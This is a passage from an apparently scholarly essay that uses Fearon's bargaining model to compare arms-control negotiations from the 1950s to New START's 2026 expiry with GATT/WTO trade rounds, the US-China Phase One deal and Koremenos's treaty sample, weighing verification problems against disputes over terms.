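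The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, concludes that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could realistically have reached, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. Fearon replies that Eisenhower and Dulles considered the race costly and were holding out for a better settlement of the whole Cold War. Evangelista accepts this about the two men but argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not mind the cost and could block concessions. Fearon points out that the Chiefs had no formal veto, though their testimony could sway Congress. The difference matters because a state that is holding out will eventually accept a good enough offer.

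The events of 1955 give some support to both readings. On 10 May, Soviet delegates accepted troop ceilings that the Western powers had proposed and offered permanent control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields. In September, the American delegate placed a reservation on all earlier American proposals. If doubts about inspection had been the main American concern, the United States should have responded to the Soviet move towards inspection by bargaining harder over the control posts, not by retreating from the terms.

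But the Soviets conceded in their offer that no system of control could be sure of finding hidden nuclear weapons. This was a large gap, because a few dozen hidden bombs could have decided a war. The Soviet refusal of wider access also made Dulles's position easy to hold, since he never had to turn down a treaty that inspectors could enforce. The difficulty of verification was probably enough on its own to prevent nuclear disarmament in the 1950s. It is a weaker explanation for the failure to limit troops, which are much harder to hide in militarily important numbers.

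Dulles's bet on American staying power turned out badly. Over the next two decades, the Soviet Union narrowed the gap in nuclear forces, and by 1972 it had more long-range missiles than the United States.

### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear missiles, bombers and defences. The Soviet Union rejected it. Eight years later the two countries signed the SALT I agreements, which froze the number of their missile launchers and limited defences against missiles. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 1964 freeze failed because the United States could not monitor it without inspectors, and that SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved enough to monitor its limits. The treaties used the euphemism "national technical means" for satellites and similar methods.

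The comparison is useful but imperfect because the terms had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. By the time serious talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet force had roughly caught up. Even a Soviet leader who did not fear inspectors would have had good reason to refuse in 1964 and accept later.

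It is also uncertain when satellites became good enough for monitoring. Fearon puts the crucial advance in the early 1960s, but Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, write that satellite surveillance arrived in the 1970s. American satellites first photographed Soviet territory in 1960, and their pictures became much sharper over the decade. If the earlier date is right, monitoring stopped being the main obstacle years before the talks began, and the imbalance in missiles explains more of the delay. In January 1967 Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warning that both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming safer. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, traces the SALT process to this letter. The Soviets at first rebuffed Johnson and agreed to talks only in 1968.

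Once the talks began, the argument was mostly about terms. Fearon reports that questions about compliance did come up, especially in the Senate and among the Joint Chiefs, but that the main obstacles were the number and placement of defensive systems, which missiles would count, and at what relative levels. Soviet negotiators wanted to count American aircraft based in Europe, because they could reach Soviet territory. American negotiators refused, since comparable Soviet aircraft could not reach the United States. The two sides put this aside in 1971 and then argued about whether to include missiles on submarines. They ended up with these limits:

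| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | about 1,600 |
| Submarine missile launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Bombers | no limit | no limit |
| Warheads on each missile | no limit | no limit |

Each side could reach its maximum for submarines only by scrapping older launchers. The Soviet Union got more launchers, but the United States had more bombers and was well ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Whether the agreement favoured one side therefore depended on whether one counted launchers, as many senators did, or bombers and warheads. In September 1972 Congress adopted Senator Henry Jackson's amendment, asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in 1974 the two governments agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missiles and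 bombers combined.

Monitoring also shaped what the negotiators limited. A satellite can count silos but cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. In 1970 the United States offered to ban multiple warheads if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection, which it had always refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban producing and deploying them but not testing them, and the United States was ahead in testing. Neither offer was likely to succeed, and both countries went on to deploy thousands of extra warheads. The problems of verification and unequal gains were hard to separate in these talks. Each side may have chosen a form of verification partly because the other would reject it.

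Together, the freeze and SALT I support both explanations in sequence, as Fearon's model would predict. Satellites made limits on launchers enforceable, and the superpowers then spent years arguing over which limits to adopt. The evidence for the first step is weaker, because satellites improved at about the same time as the balance of forces became more equal, which makes their effects hard to separate.

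### Arms control as a way to gain an advantage

The Pentagon's conduct during SALT suggests that some officials cared more about the terms than about detecting cheating. Maurer distinguishes three aims governments can have in arms control, which are to reduce weapons, to stabilize the balance of forces, or to gain an advantage over a rival. He shows that the Nixon administration pursued stability and advantage at once. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best."

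The dispute centred on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to shoot down incoming missiles. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted to deploy one at 12 sites. After the Senate approved the first phase by a single tie-breaking vote in August 1969, Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, and began to favour strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet side immediately accepted in principle.

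Then Congress seemed willing to fund more sites, and Laird and Packard changed their minds. In 1971 the Defense Department insisted on four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators spent much of a year pressing this demand, which they reduced to two for one, while the Soviet delegation held to the equal terms it had already accepted. The treaty of May 1972 allowed two sites each. The delay occurred because the United States reopened the terms when its prospects improved, not because of inspection.

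A complete ban on ABM systems would also have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation. The final treaty instead relied on technical definitions of what counted as a component, including the permitted power of radars. Laird and Packard opposed a complete ban because they wanted to keep testing, and Maurer concludes that they accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating to preserve a possible American lead. Their position is unusually strong evidence for this, since officials who wanted an excuse to reject the treaty would have demanded the tightest verification available, and Laird and Packard argued for less.

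Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2014) asked why only some agreements between adversaries include verification, and gave more weight to uncertainty caused by domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman say it uses a broader idea of the drawbacks of transparency. That idea fits the ABM Treaty better than their own, because easier verification threatened the Pentagon's test programme rather than its secrets.

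Coe and Vaynman reply to Maurer that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it through a treaty, without the expense of an arms race. This holds only if the two sides agree about how a race would end. Suppose that the issues in dispute are worth 100 and that a race would cost each side 5. If both expect a race to end in a 60–40 split in favour of the United States, the United States will accept anything above 55 and the Soviet Union anything above 35, which leaves 10 to share. If the United States expects to finish with 70 and the Soviet Union expects 50, they will demand at least 65 and 45. These add up to 110, so no treaty can satisfy both, however good the inspectors are. Dulles in 1955 and Laird in 1971 both had this kind of confidence in the future.

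Trachtenberg (2025), a former American defence official, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same treaty in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that Moscow used the ABM Treaty to hold back American technology while it built up its offensive missiles, and that rivals with opposed aims cannot reach worthwhile agreements. Maurer's evidence weakens this one-sided account by showing that American officials also sought an advantage. It also shows that two governments can seek an advantage over each other and still sign, provided each expects to benefit from the same terms.

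### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty in the series that began with SALT I. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Because satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, the treaty provided for on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, but the two governments still extended the treaty by five years in 2021.

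In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russia's strategic bomber bases, which were among the places inspectors would have visited. The suspension appears to reflect the transparency-security trade-off, made worse by the war, but it may also have been leverage. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) notes that Russian officials had an incentive to keep the revival of arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine.

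The limits outlasted the inspections, whose loss was not the main stated reason for letting the limits lapse. In 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026) adds that he wanted Washington not to upset the balance in other ways, particularly by expanding its missile defences. President Donald Trump called the idea good but did not take it up. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

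American officials answered Putin by talking mainly about who the treaty left out. A government worried mainly about cheating might instead have asked for the inspectors back. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was now impossible without China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. American diplomats met Russian and Chinese officials separately in Geneva later that February, but China's ambassador ruled out three-way negotiations. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) gives China's stated reason, which is that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts the American and Russian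 stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each.

China's position resembles Japan's in the 1920s, except that China has not accepted a lower ratio and nobody has offered it much in return. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let it more than double its arsenal, while a freeze or equal percentage cuts would make its inferiority permanent. Perkovich notes that American strategists believe the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and therefore needs stronger forces than either. If Washington took this to mean as many warheads as the other two combined, and Russia insisted on equality with Washington, both demands could be met only if China had no warheads. Russia also wants the British and French arsenals to count on the Western side, which makes it even harder to agree on limits.

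Some of these demands may not be serious. Perkovich writes that recent American administrations have proposed terms they knew China would refuse, because the proposals helped win support in Washington for new weapons. If so, the dispute over China conceals a lack of interest in any agreement. Weisiger similarly argues that the leaders of all three powers have not seen the absence of limits as harmful enough to worry about, and he thinks it took the Cuban missile crisis to change this during the Cold War. Egel and Vaynman, who are more hopeful, recommend that the United States consider unequal terms and be willing to negotiate over its missile defences. They also suggest that a deal between two of the powers may be possible even if one among all three is not.

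None of this had produced negotiations by the end of 2026. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026) reports. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and did not mention a treaty to cut arsenals. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to claim that nuclear arms control talks would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirmed that the United States was not negotiating with Russia or China in any format.

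If China agreed on numbers, verification could easily become the next obstacle. A country with a few hundred warheads depends more on keeping their locations secret than a country with thousands, since an enemy that knew the locations might hope to destroy most of them in a first strike. China has long been more secretive about its nuclear forces than the United States, and if Coe and Vaynman are right, it would probably find inspection unusually dangerous. China may therefore sincerely object to unequal arsenals and also be staying out of talks to avoid inspection.

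## Trade negotiations

Governments can easily check each other's tariffs. Customs authorities publish the rates, importers pay them, and exporters whose goods are charged more than a treaty allows will complain to their own governments. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed in 1947, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over its work in 1995, each member lists the highest tariffs it may charge. These lists contain nothing of military use to an enemy. If hidden cheating and fear of inspection were the main reasons states fail to cooperate, tariff talks should be short.

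Some other trade barriers are much harder to see. A state-owned bank can lend to a steel mill at a low rate, and a ministry can write a safety standard that only local products meet. The same governments, in the same talks, often make some promises that anyone can check and others that outsiders struggle to check, so trade allows a comparison between the two.

### Bargaining against the clock

In the Kennedy Round of 1964–67, the GATT members aimed to halve industrial tariffs. The European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union, objected that this favoured the United States. Halving a 40 percent tariff leaves 20 percent, which can still keep imports out, while halving a 12 percent tariff leaves very little protection. Because the cut was a general rule, the members argued over exceptions to it. Casadio (1973) covers separate problems in aluminium, paper, steel and textiles,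 as well as an EEC plan that dealt with the total support each country gave its farmers.

The Europeans particularly resented the American Selling Price, a customs rule for certain chemicals. It set the duty as a percentage of what American producers charged instead of what the importer paid. If an imported chemical cost $60 and the American one cost $100, a 40 percent duty came to $40, or two-thirds of the import's price. The rule was written into American law, so nobody had to uncover it.

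The negotiators settled in May 1967, weeks before the American president's authority to cut tariffs expired. Fearon quotes John Evans, who wrote a history of the round and thought the timing was no coincidence. The Americans wanted to be certain that nobody would concede more, while other governments expected Washington to give way because it could not let the talks fail. They became less confident of this when the administration did not ask Congress for more time.

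One promise did raise doubts about enforcement, because it depended on Congress. American negotiators could only promise to seek repeal of the American Selling Price rule, so the EEC made some of its tariff cuts on chemicals conditional on repeal. Congress never acted, as everyone could see at the time, and the rule survived until the next round produced a code on customs valuation.

The Uruguay Round opened in 1986, and disputes over farm subsidies delayed it for years. By late 1990 the United States wanted to cut domestic farm support by 75 percent and export subsidies by 90 percent over ten years. The European Community offered 30 percent, counted from 1986 to include cuts it had already made. The talks broke down in Brussels that December. Congress extended the president's negotiating authority to June 1993, but that deadline also passed without a deal. The governments reached one on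 15 December 1993, when a further extension was about to run out. Their agreement included a 21 percent cut in the volume of subsidised farm exports over six years.

Deadlines seem to have worked only when the parties found them credible. Fearon notes that the 1990 deadline may have been less credible than the 1967 one because the law already allowed a two-year extension.

According to Fearon, the major obstacles in the Kennedy, Tokyo and Uruguay rounds were not problems of monitoring or enforcement, and governments bargained hard over farm subsidies because they expected the result to bind them. The record fits his argument, but it also fits a domestic explanation. In 1992 the European Community reformed its farm policy, partly to control its own spending, by cutting price supports and increasing direct payments to farmers. It could then accept limits it had refused in 1990. The Community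 probably needed some of that time to change its policy at home, and was not just waiting for Washington to give in.

The negotiators wrote the farm agreement so that members could check compliance. Import quotas were hard to compare, so members agreed to convert them into tariffs. This made later violations easier to spot, but it also gave governments a reason to overstate how much protection their quotas had provided. Several did so and were able to start with very high tariffs.

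### The collapse of July 2008

The Doha Round began in 2001, and ministers came close to a deal in Geneva in July 2008. Pascal Lamy, the director-general of the WTO, said they had narrowed their differences on 18 of 20 topics before getting stuck on the nineteenth, a special safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged.

Negotiators disagreed about how far imports had to surge before a country could raise tariffs above its existing ceilings. Lamy's compromise set the trigger at 40 percent above the recent level of imports. India and its allies wanted a trigger of around 10 to 15 percent to protect poor farmers, but the United States feared that a low trigger would penalise normal growth in trade. If the recent level is the average of the previous three years, imports that grow by a steady 10 percent a year are always about 21 percent above it, which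 would set off India's safeguard every year without ever reaching Lamy's trigger.

The governments disagreed about whether farmers in poor countries or foreign exporters should bear more of the risk. They did not dispute how to check compliance, because customs records would have shown whether a country had met either trigger.

The United States also offered to cap its most trade-distorting farm support at about $14.5 billion a year. High crop prices were keeping its spending well below that level, so other governments could see that the cap would not force any immediate cuts. They also had reason to wonder whether Congress would accept a deal, since the president's negotiating authority had lapsed in 2007, and closer monitoring would not have made Congress more predictable. The package may also have offered the large exporters too little to be worth a political fight, in which case the round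 failed partly for lack of mutual interest.

Governments thought all three rounds were worth holding, so the selection effect applies to them. The effect matters less for tariffs than for missiles, because tariffs would be easy to monitor even if no one negotiated over them.

### Relative gains and the Tokyo Round

One objection to this account is that governments may have had a more serious concern than getting a better deal. Grieco, in *Cooperation among Nations*, argued that states are "defensive positionalists", which often refuse to cooperate because a joint project might benefit their partners more than themselves. His evidence came from the Tokyo Round of 1973–79, which produced codes on non-tariff barriers. One code, according to the World Bank, aimed to keep technical regulations and standards from impeding trade. The codes were separate treaties, so one could fail without causing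 the others to fail.

Grieco studied how the codes fared between 1980 and 1987, including how well members obeyed the rules, developed them further and settled disputes. He thought fear of unequal gains explained the difficulties between the United States and the European Community better than fear of cheating did. If he was right about two allies, the same fear should be considerably stronger between rivals.

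Two theoretical replies appeared in 1991. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two states. Suppose a state judges a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all the others, and a deal gives A 2 and B 4. If A and B are the only states, A falls behind by 2 and refuses. If there is a third state, C, that gains nothing, the others gain 2 on average and A breaks even. With five states, three of which gain nothing, A comes out ahead by 1. Refusing is also risky, because B may make the same deal with C, which in the three-state case would leave A 3 behind the average.

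Snidal recognised that this reply is weaker when two states worry about each other far more than about anyone else. The reply works fairly well for Europe and the United States in the 1980s, when both also had to worry about Japan.

Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. Relative gains matter if a rival could profitably use them in a war. In the earlier example, B refused Treaty X because A could later use its lead to take 3 from B. A would have reason to do so if it would lose only 1 by fighting. If A would lose 5, it would leave B alone, so B accepts the treaty. B wants the same thing in both cases, and only A's losses from fighting differ. On this view, relative gains should have done little to prevent cooperation between Washington and Brussels.

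Fearon criticises the evidence for the relative-gains argument. He regards relative gains as a commitment problem, so he thinks a researcher must show that leaders feared a partner would later use its gains for military threats or economic extortion. Grieco appears to accept that military considerations were not at issue in his cases. Michael Mastanduno, who found similar worries in American trade policy towards Japan, wrote that "The immediate concern was not military security, but economic well-being." Both counted worries about faster growth abroad as support for the relative-gains argument. But a government that worries its computer firms will never catch up in an industry where the largest producer has the lowest costs is defending its own future income, which is a normal reason to bargain hard.

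Fearon seems right about the Tokyo Round, though his distinction is hard to apply. An official who complains that a deal helps foreign chipmakers more than domestic ones could be thinking of jobs, future coercion or both. In response to the suggestion that states could simply rebalance the gains, Grieco argued that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to fix this as a matter of course. This is true, but it doesn't explain why they fail to fix it. Fearon mentions one possible reason besides a dispute over terms. If states are very averse to risk and cannot predict who will gain more, they might prefer no agreement to any division they could write down in advance.

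### Subsidies and slow rulings

Subsidies better illustrate how trade rules work when compliance is hard to see. WTO rules require members to report their subsidies regularly, but dozens of members have filed nothing for recent reporting periods. Some lack the staff, while others have little reason to volunteer evidence that a trading partner could use in a complaint, and there is no serious penalty for not reporting. China joined the WTO in 2001 but did not report any subsidies by its local governments until 2016. In 2011 the United States reported about 200 Chinese programmes itself, under a rule that allows one member to report another's subsidies.

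Members can also agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a country has complied. In 2018 the United States claimed that India's price support for wheat was worth more than 60 percent of the crop, against a limit of 10 percent. India's reports had shown far less, partly because India counted only the grain the government bought, while the United States counted the whole harvest. Suppose a government guarantees a price of $20 a sack when the reference price is $12, and buys 30 sacks of a harvest of 100. The support is $240 by India's method and $800 by the American one, or 12 and 40 percent of a crop worth $2,000. The negotiators of the Uruguay Round had written rules vague enough for both sides to defend their method.

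Governments have made subsidy agreements despite missing information of this kind, which is some evidence that verification is not the main obstacle. The missing information may still have weakened the agreements, because a government that expects others to hide subsidies has less reason to give up its own. This effect would not show up as a breakdown in talks.

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking the rules, an independent panel can examine the evidence and publish a ruling. This helps honest governments, because third countries learn who broke the rules and there is a limit on how far the winner may retaliate. But rulings take time. In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on many steel imports. The final ruling against it came in November 2003, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs in December, when the European Union was preparing to retaliate.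 By then the American steel industry had been protected for 21 months, and WTO remedies do not require a government to repay past losses.

Foreign steelmakers knew about the tariffs from the first day, so the delay came entirely from the response. A slow response lengthens Fearon's detection lag just as slow detection does. The response has become even slower since December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body fell below the number of judges it needs to hear appeals because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can now file an appeal that no one can hear, unless it has joined a substitute arrangement that some members set up.

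### Paying for temporary protection

The steel tariffs were supposed to be a legal safeguard, a type of escape clause that lets a government temporarily suspend a promise. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained why governments that want strong agreements might include such clauses. In their model, two countries repeatedly set trade barriers, and each faces domestic pressure for protection that varies unpredictably. Neither country can measure the pressure on the other, so it can't tell whether a government that asks for relief badly needs it or is taking advantage.

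Rosendorff and Milner's solution is to let a government protect an industry if it gives something up in return. Suppose that protection is usually worth 1 to the government, but is worth 8 in a year of severe political pressure. Protection harms the trading partner by 4. If the government breaks the agreement outright, the partner ends cooperation, and the government loses 7.

| Price of using the clause | Normal year | Year of severe pressure |
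|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | protects the industry | protects the industry |
| 4 | complies | protects the industry and pays |
| 10 | complies | breaks the agreement |

If the price of using the escape clause is 0.5, it is too low for the agreement to achieve anything. If the price is 10, the government does better by breaking the agreement, which costs it only 7. A price of 4 fully compensates the partner and preserves the agreement. Nobody needs to examine the government's claims about domestic pressure, because a government that valued using the clause at only 1 would not pay 4 for it. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, the institution's main job is to confirm that the government has paid, which is much easier to verify than political pressure.

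Rosendorff and Milner also argue that an escape clause makes the first agreement easier to reach because it reassures states that the division of gains is not permanent. This would reduce the difficulty that Fearon associates with a long shadow of the future.

The 2008 collapse shows a limit to this argument, because the main dispute was over the escape clause itself. India and the United States could not agree on how easy it should be to use. The right penalty for using an escape clause is also hard to set. Existing WTO rules often let a government use a safeguard for up to three years before its partners may retaliate, so at first there may be almost no penalty. The method also works only when money or market access can make up for the harm, which depends on what the agreement covers.

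### The purchase agreement of 2020

In January 2020 the United States and China signed the Phase One agreement, which paused a trade war that had begun in 2018. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. The American government's summary, *China Phase One Agreement* (2020), called the deal "historic and enforceable" and praised its "strong dispute resolution system". Mayer Brown's *US-China Phase One Trade Deal* (2020) explains that if consultations failed, the complaining side could take proportionate measures of its own, probably tariffs.

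China's promise to buy more American goods under the phase one agreement was easy to check, because the agreement named official trade data from both countries as the measure of success. The economist Chad Bown used these data to publish an independent monthly count. *US-China phase one tracker* (Bown, 2021) reported that China bought 58 percent of the goods it had promised for 2020 according to Chinese import statistics, and 59 percent according to American export statistics. The gap was wider for farm products, at 64 percent in the Chinese statistics and 82 percent in the American ones, but both showed a shortfall.

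China had promised to buy $502.4 billion of US exports over two years but ultimately bought $288.8 billion, according to *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022). This was $13.6 billion less than two years of purchases at the 2017 level, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion.

| | Share of the two-year commitment that China bought |
|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% |
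| Manufactured goods | 59% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |
| Total | 57% |

It was clear early on that China was behind. By the end of June 2020, its purchases had reached only 54 percent of a proportionate target, although the agreement required it to meet only the annual totals. Yet the United States did not use the agreement's remedy to impose tariffs over the missing purchases. The Office of the US Trade Representative opened a formal investigation into China's compliance on 24 October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended (USTR, 2025). The investigation would also consider how to respond (Federal Register, 2025). It relied on an American trade law, and Baker Botts' *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* (2025) points out that the notice of the investigation did not mention the agreement's own dispute procedure.

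The shortfall shows that detecting non-performance is not enough to deter it or make the other side respond. It doesn't establish that China cheated deliberately, because the trade data measured what China bought, not how hard its government tried to meet the targets. Bown lists several causes outside the Chinese government's control. Tourism and business travel collapsed in the pandemic, airlines stopped flying the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and the American energy industry reportedly warned that it could not supply what the deal required. China bears more responsibility for other causes. It kept its retaliatory tariffs in place, which discouraged private buyers, and its total goods imports rose by 31 percent in 2021.

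The target was also a poor one. Over the two years, China would have had to buy about 66 percent more than at 2017 levels, starting from a year when the trade war had depressed American sales. Bown thinks signing something so unrealistic shows some bad faith on both sides. Hsieh (2022) welcomed the failure, arguing that China could have met the targets only with the opaque, non-market methods that American firms had long complained about. Fearon expects governments to sign vague commitments when they doubt they can enforce a real one, but Phase One suggests that a commitment with exact numbers can serve the same political purpose.

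Washington's weak response has several possible explanations. The United States had kept most of its tariffs, so it had fewer new ones to threaten, and adding more would have raised costs for American companies. The pandemic gave China a plausible excuse. American officials may also have valued the rest of the deal, which had stopped the trade war from escalating and removed some barriers to farm exports. In the model's terms, the United States could see the violation immediately, but punishing it would have hurt the United States enough that China had little to fear.

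### Trade bargaining up to late 2026

The trade war resumed in 2025, after Trump returned to office. That October, days after the Phase One investigation opened, he and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. The timing suggests that the old shortfall had become a bargaining chip. Each side suspended a 24 percent tariff and kept one of 10 percent. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they extended the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that China also continued to suspend port fees and restrictions on 27 American entities, while Washington kept some of its own restrictions on hold.

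The two governments have found it easier to hold back tariffs than to deliver purchases and minerals. Either side can see a new tariff at once and restore its own, and such quick retaliation supports cooperation in a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. JC Post's *U.S., China extend trade truce* (2026) reports that China had bought American soybeans strongly but lagged on other farm products. In November, it was on track to meet its soybean pledge but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). Shipments of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, remained far below their level before the trade war escalated. American officials could count the missing shipments, and they complained. In early November, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, asked China for "concrete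 actions" on farm purchases and minerals, as The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026) reports.

American promises were uncertain too. The Supreme Court had overturned Trump's emergency tariffs earlier in 2026, and the administration planned to replace them under another law. China could follow this in the news, and warned that it might adjust its own measures in response. The uncertainty came from American domestic institutions, as it had with the American Selling Price in the 1960s.

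The governments were also still bargaining over a wider deal. Veja's *China adia tarifas contra os EUA e prolonga acordo comercial até janeiro* (2026) describes an unfinished package of mutual tariff cuts covering about $60 billion of trade, including some $17 billion of American farm goods. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives $30 billion, which would be consistent if it refers to each side's share. A new Board of Trade, which the governments had agreed in May to create, first met on 13 November. Trump planned to ask for more farm purchases when he met Xi in Shenzhen six days later, but China's official account of the meeting mentioned neither those purchases nor the truce. The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the tariff deal as unfinished.

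Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan quoted by Head Topics, thought China aimed to prolong the talks. That would fit a war of attrition in which China is comfortable with the existing truce, or a government that sees no better deal available while American tariff law is changing. The short extensions allow for either strategy, and they give each side a regular chance to withdraw concessions if the other disappoints it.

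### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Trade agreements can survive a lot of cheating because most violations do limited harm. Foreign mills lost sales during 21 months of illegal steel tariffs, but they could start selling again once the tariffs ended. A state that spent 21 months secretly building a decisive weapon, however, might leave its rival unable to respond. Trade negotiators can also accept vague rules or slow dispute panels that would be reckless in an agreement on nuclear warheads.

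Monitoring is easier in trade partly because companies do much of it. An exporter that loses sales to an illegal tariff has an immediate reason to find out why and to press its government for help. No private firm has the same reason or ability to look for hidden missiles. Reporting a subsidy may embarrass a government or invite a complaint, but it seldom helps an enemy choose targets. The long tariff rounds therefore show that disputes over terms can block agreement even when monitoring is easy, but they provide almost no evidence about how often the transparency-security trade-off would block one when monitoring is hard.

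Compensation is also easier in trade, because a government that raises one tariff can lower another. Even a trade war usually leaves both sides able to resume trading later. Powell's argument suggests that this changes when one side could use its gains against the other, and some trade now seems closer to that situation than the Tokyo Round was. China can use its control over rare earths to coerce other governments, and the United States can do the same with its limits on chip exports. In those markets, a state may reasonably refuse a profitable deal because it fears depending on its partner, even if it is sure the partner will deliver this year.

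## Samples of treaties and controlled experiments

Missile treaties and tariff rounds are only a small part of what governments negotiate. About 500 new international agreements entered into force in 2013, according to Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*. Another chapter of the same book, *The COIL sample* (2016), warns that famous cases mislead. People who study only the WTO may conclude that every economic agreement has to overcome a Prisoners' Dilemma, and people who study only the best-known human rights conventions may conclude that no human rights agreement does. A random sample of treaties avoids this bias. Experiments have a different advantage because a researcher can change the quality of monitoring or the inequality of the gains while keeping everything else the same.

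### Which problems lie behind 234 agreements

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew her sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, the collection in which governments register their agreements. The sample, described in *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012), contains 103 agreements on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security. She excluded agreements between a single state and an international organisation, and those that only carried out an earlier treaty. The economic agreements came from the headings for monetary matters, investment, finance and agricultural commodities, so the sample is of little use for studying tariffs.

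*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes how two separate teams coded the agreements. One team researched each agreement's purpose and background and judged which problems the governments had faced. The other answered more than 500 questions about the agreement's design. Separating the teams was important because someone who has just read an inspection clause will easily conclude that the parties were worried about cheating. The second team trained for nine months. At least two of its coders read each agreement, and they disagreed on about 4 percent of the questions with fixed answers. Judging the underlying problem is harder, and Koremenos acknowledges that her coders had to infer it.

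Coders recorded a problem only when it was severe, and one agreement could have several. According to *Coding rules* (2016), an agreement has an enforcement problem if a state would gain by cheating while its partner complied. Arms control agreements usually have this problem, but agreements on women's rights usually don't, because a country whose partner stops letting women vote has no reason to do the same. The 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Öresund, the strait between them, had an enforcement problem because towns and factories could save money by polluting. It also had what Koremenos calls uncertainty about behaviour, because nobody could see all the discharges.

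Uncertainty about behaviour is the category closest to a verification problem. Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, report how common each problem was:

| Share of agreements with a severe problem of ... | Economics | Environment | Human rights | Security | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distribution | 18% | 19% | 56% | 26% | 27% |
| enforcement | 37% | 40% | 27% | 26% | 33% |
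| uncertainty about behaviour | 2% | 42% | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| uncertainty about how the world works | 78% | 67% | 27% | 45% | 60% |

These figures come from a working draft. An article by Koremenos, also called *The Continent of International Law*, puts the share with an enforcement problem at 30 percent instead of 33.

Disputes over terms and doubts about compliance were about equally common overall, but this depends on the mix of subjects. Economic agreements make up 44 percent of the sample and almost never involved doubts about compliance. If the four subjects had equal weight, the figures would be 33 percent for doubts about compliance and 30 percent for disputes over terms. The differences between subjects are more informative. Doubts about compliance were clearly more common than disputes over terms in security agreements, and less common in economic ones. This fits the contrast between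 arms control and trade, although 43 percent of the security agreements is only about 20 treaties.

### Agreements that never formed

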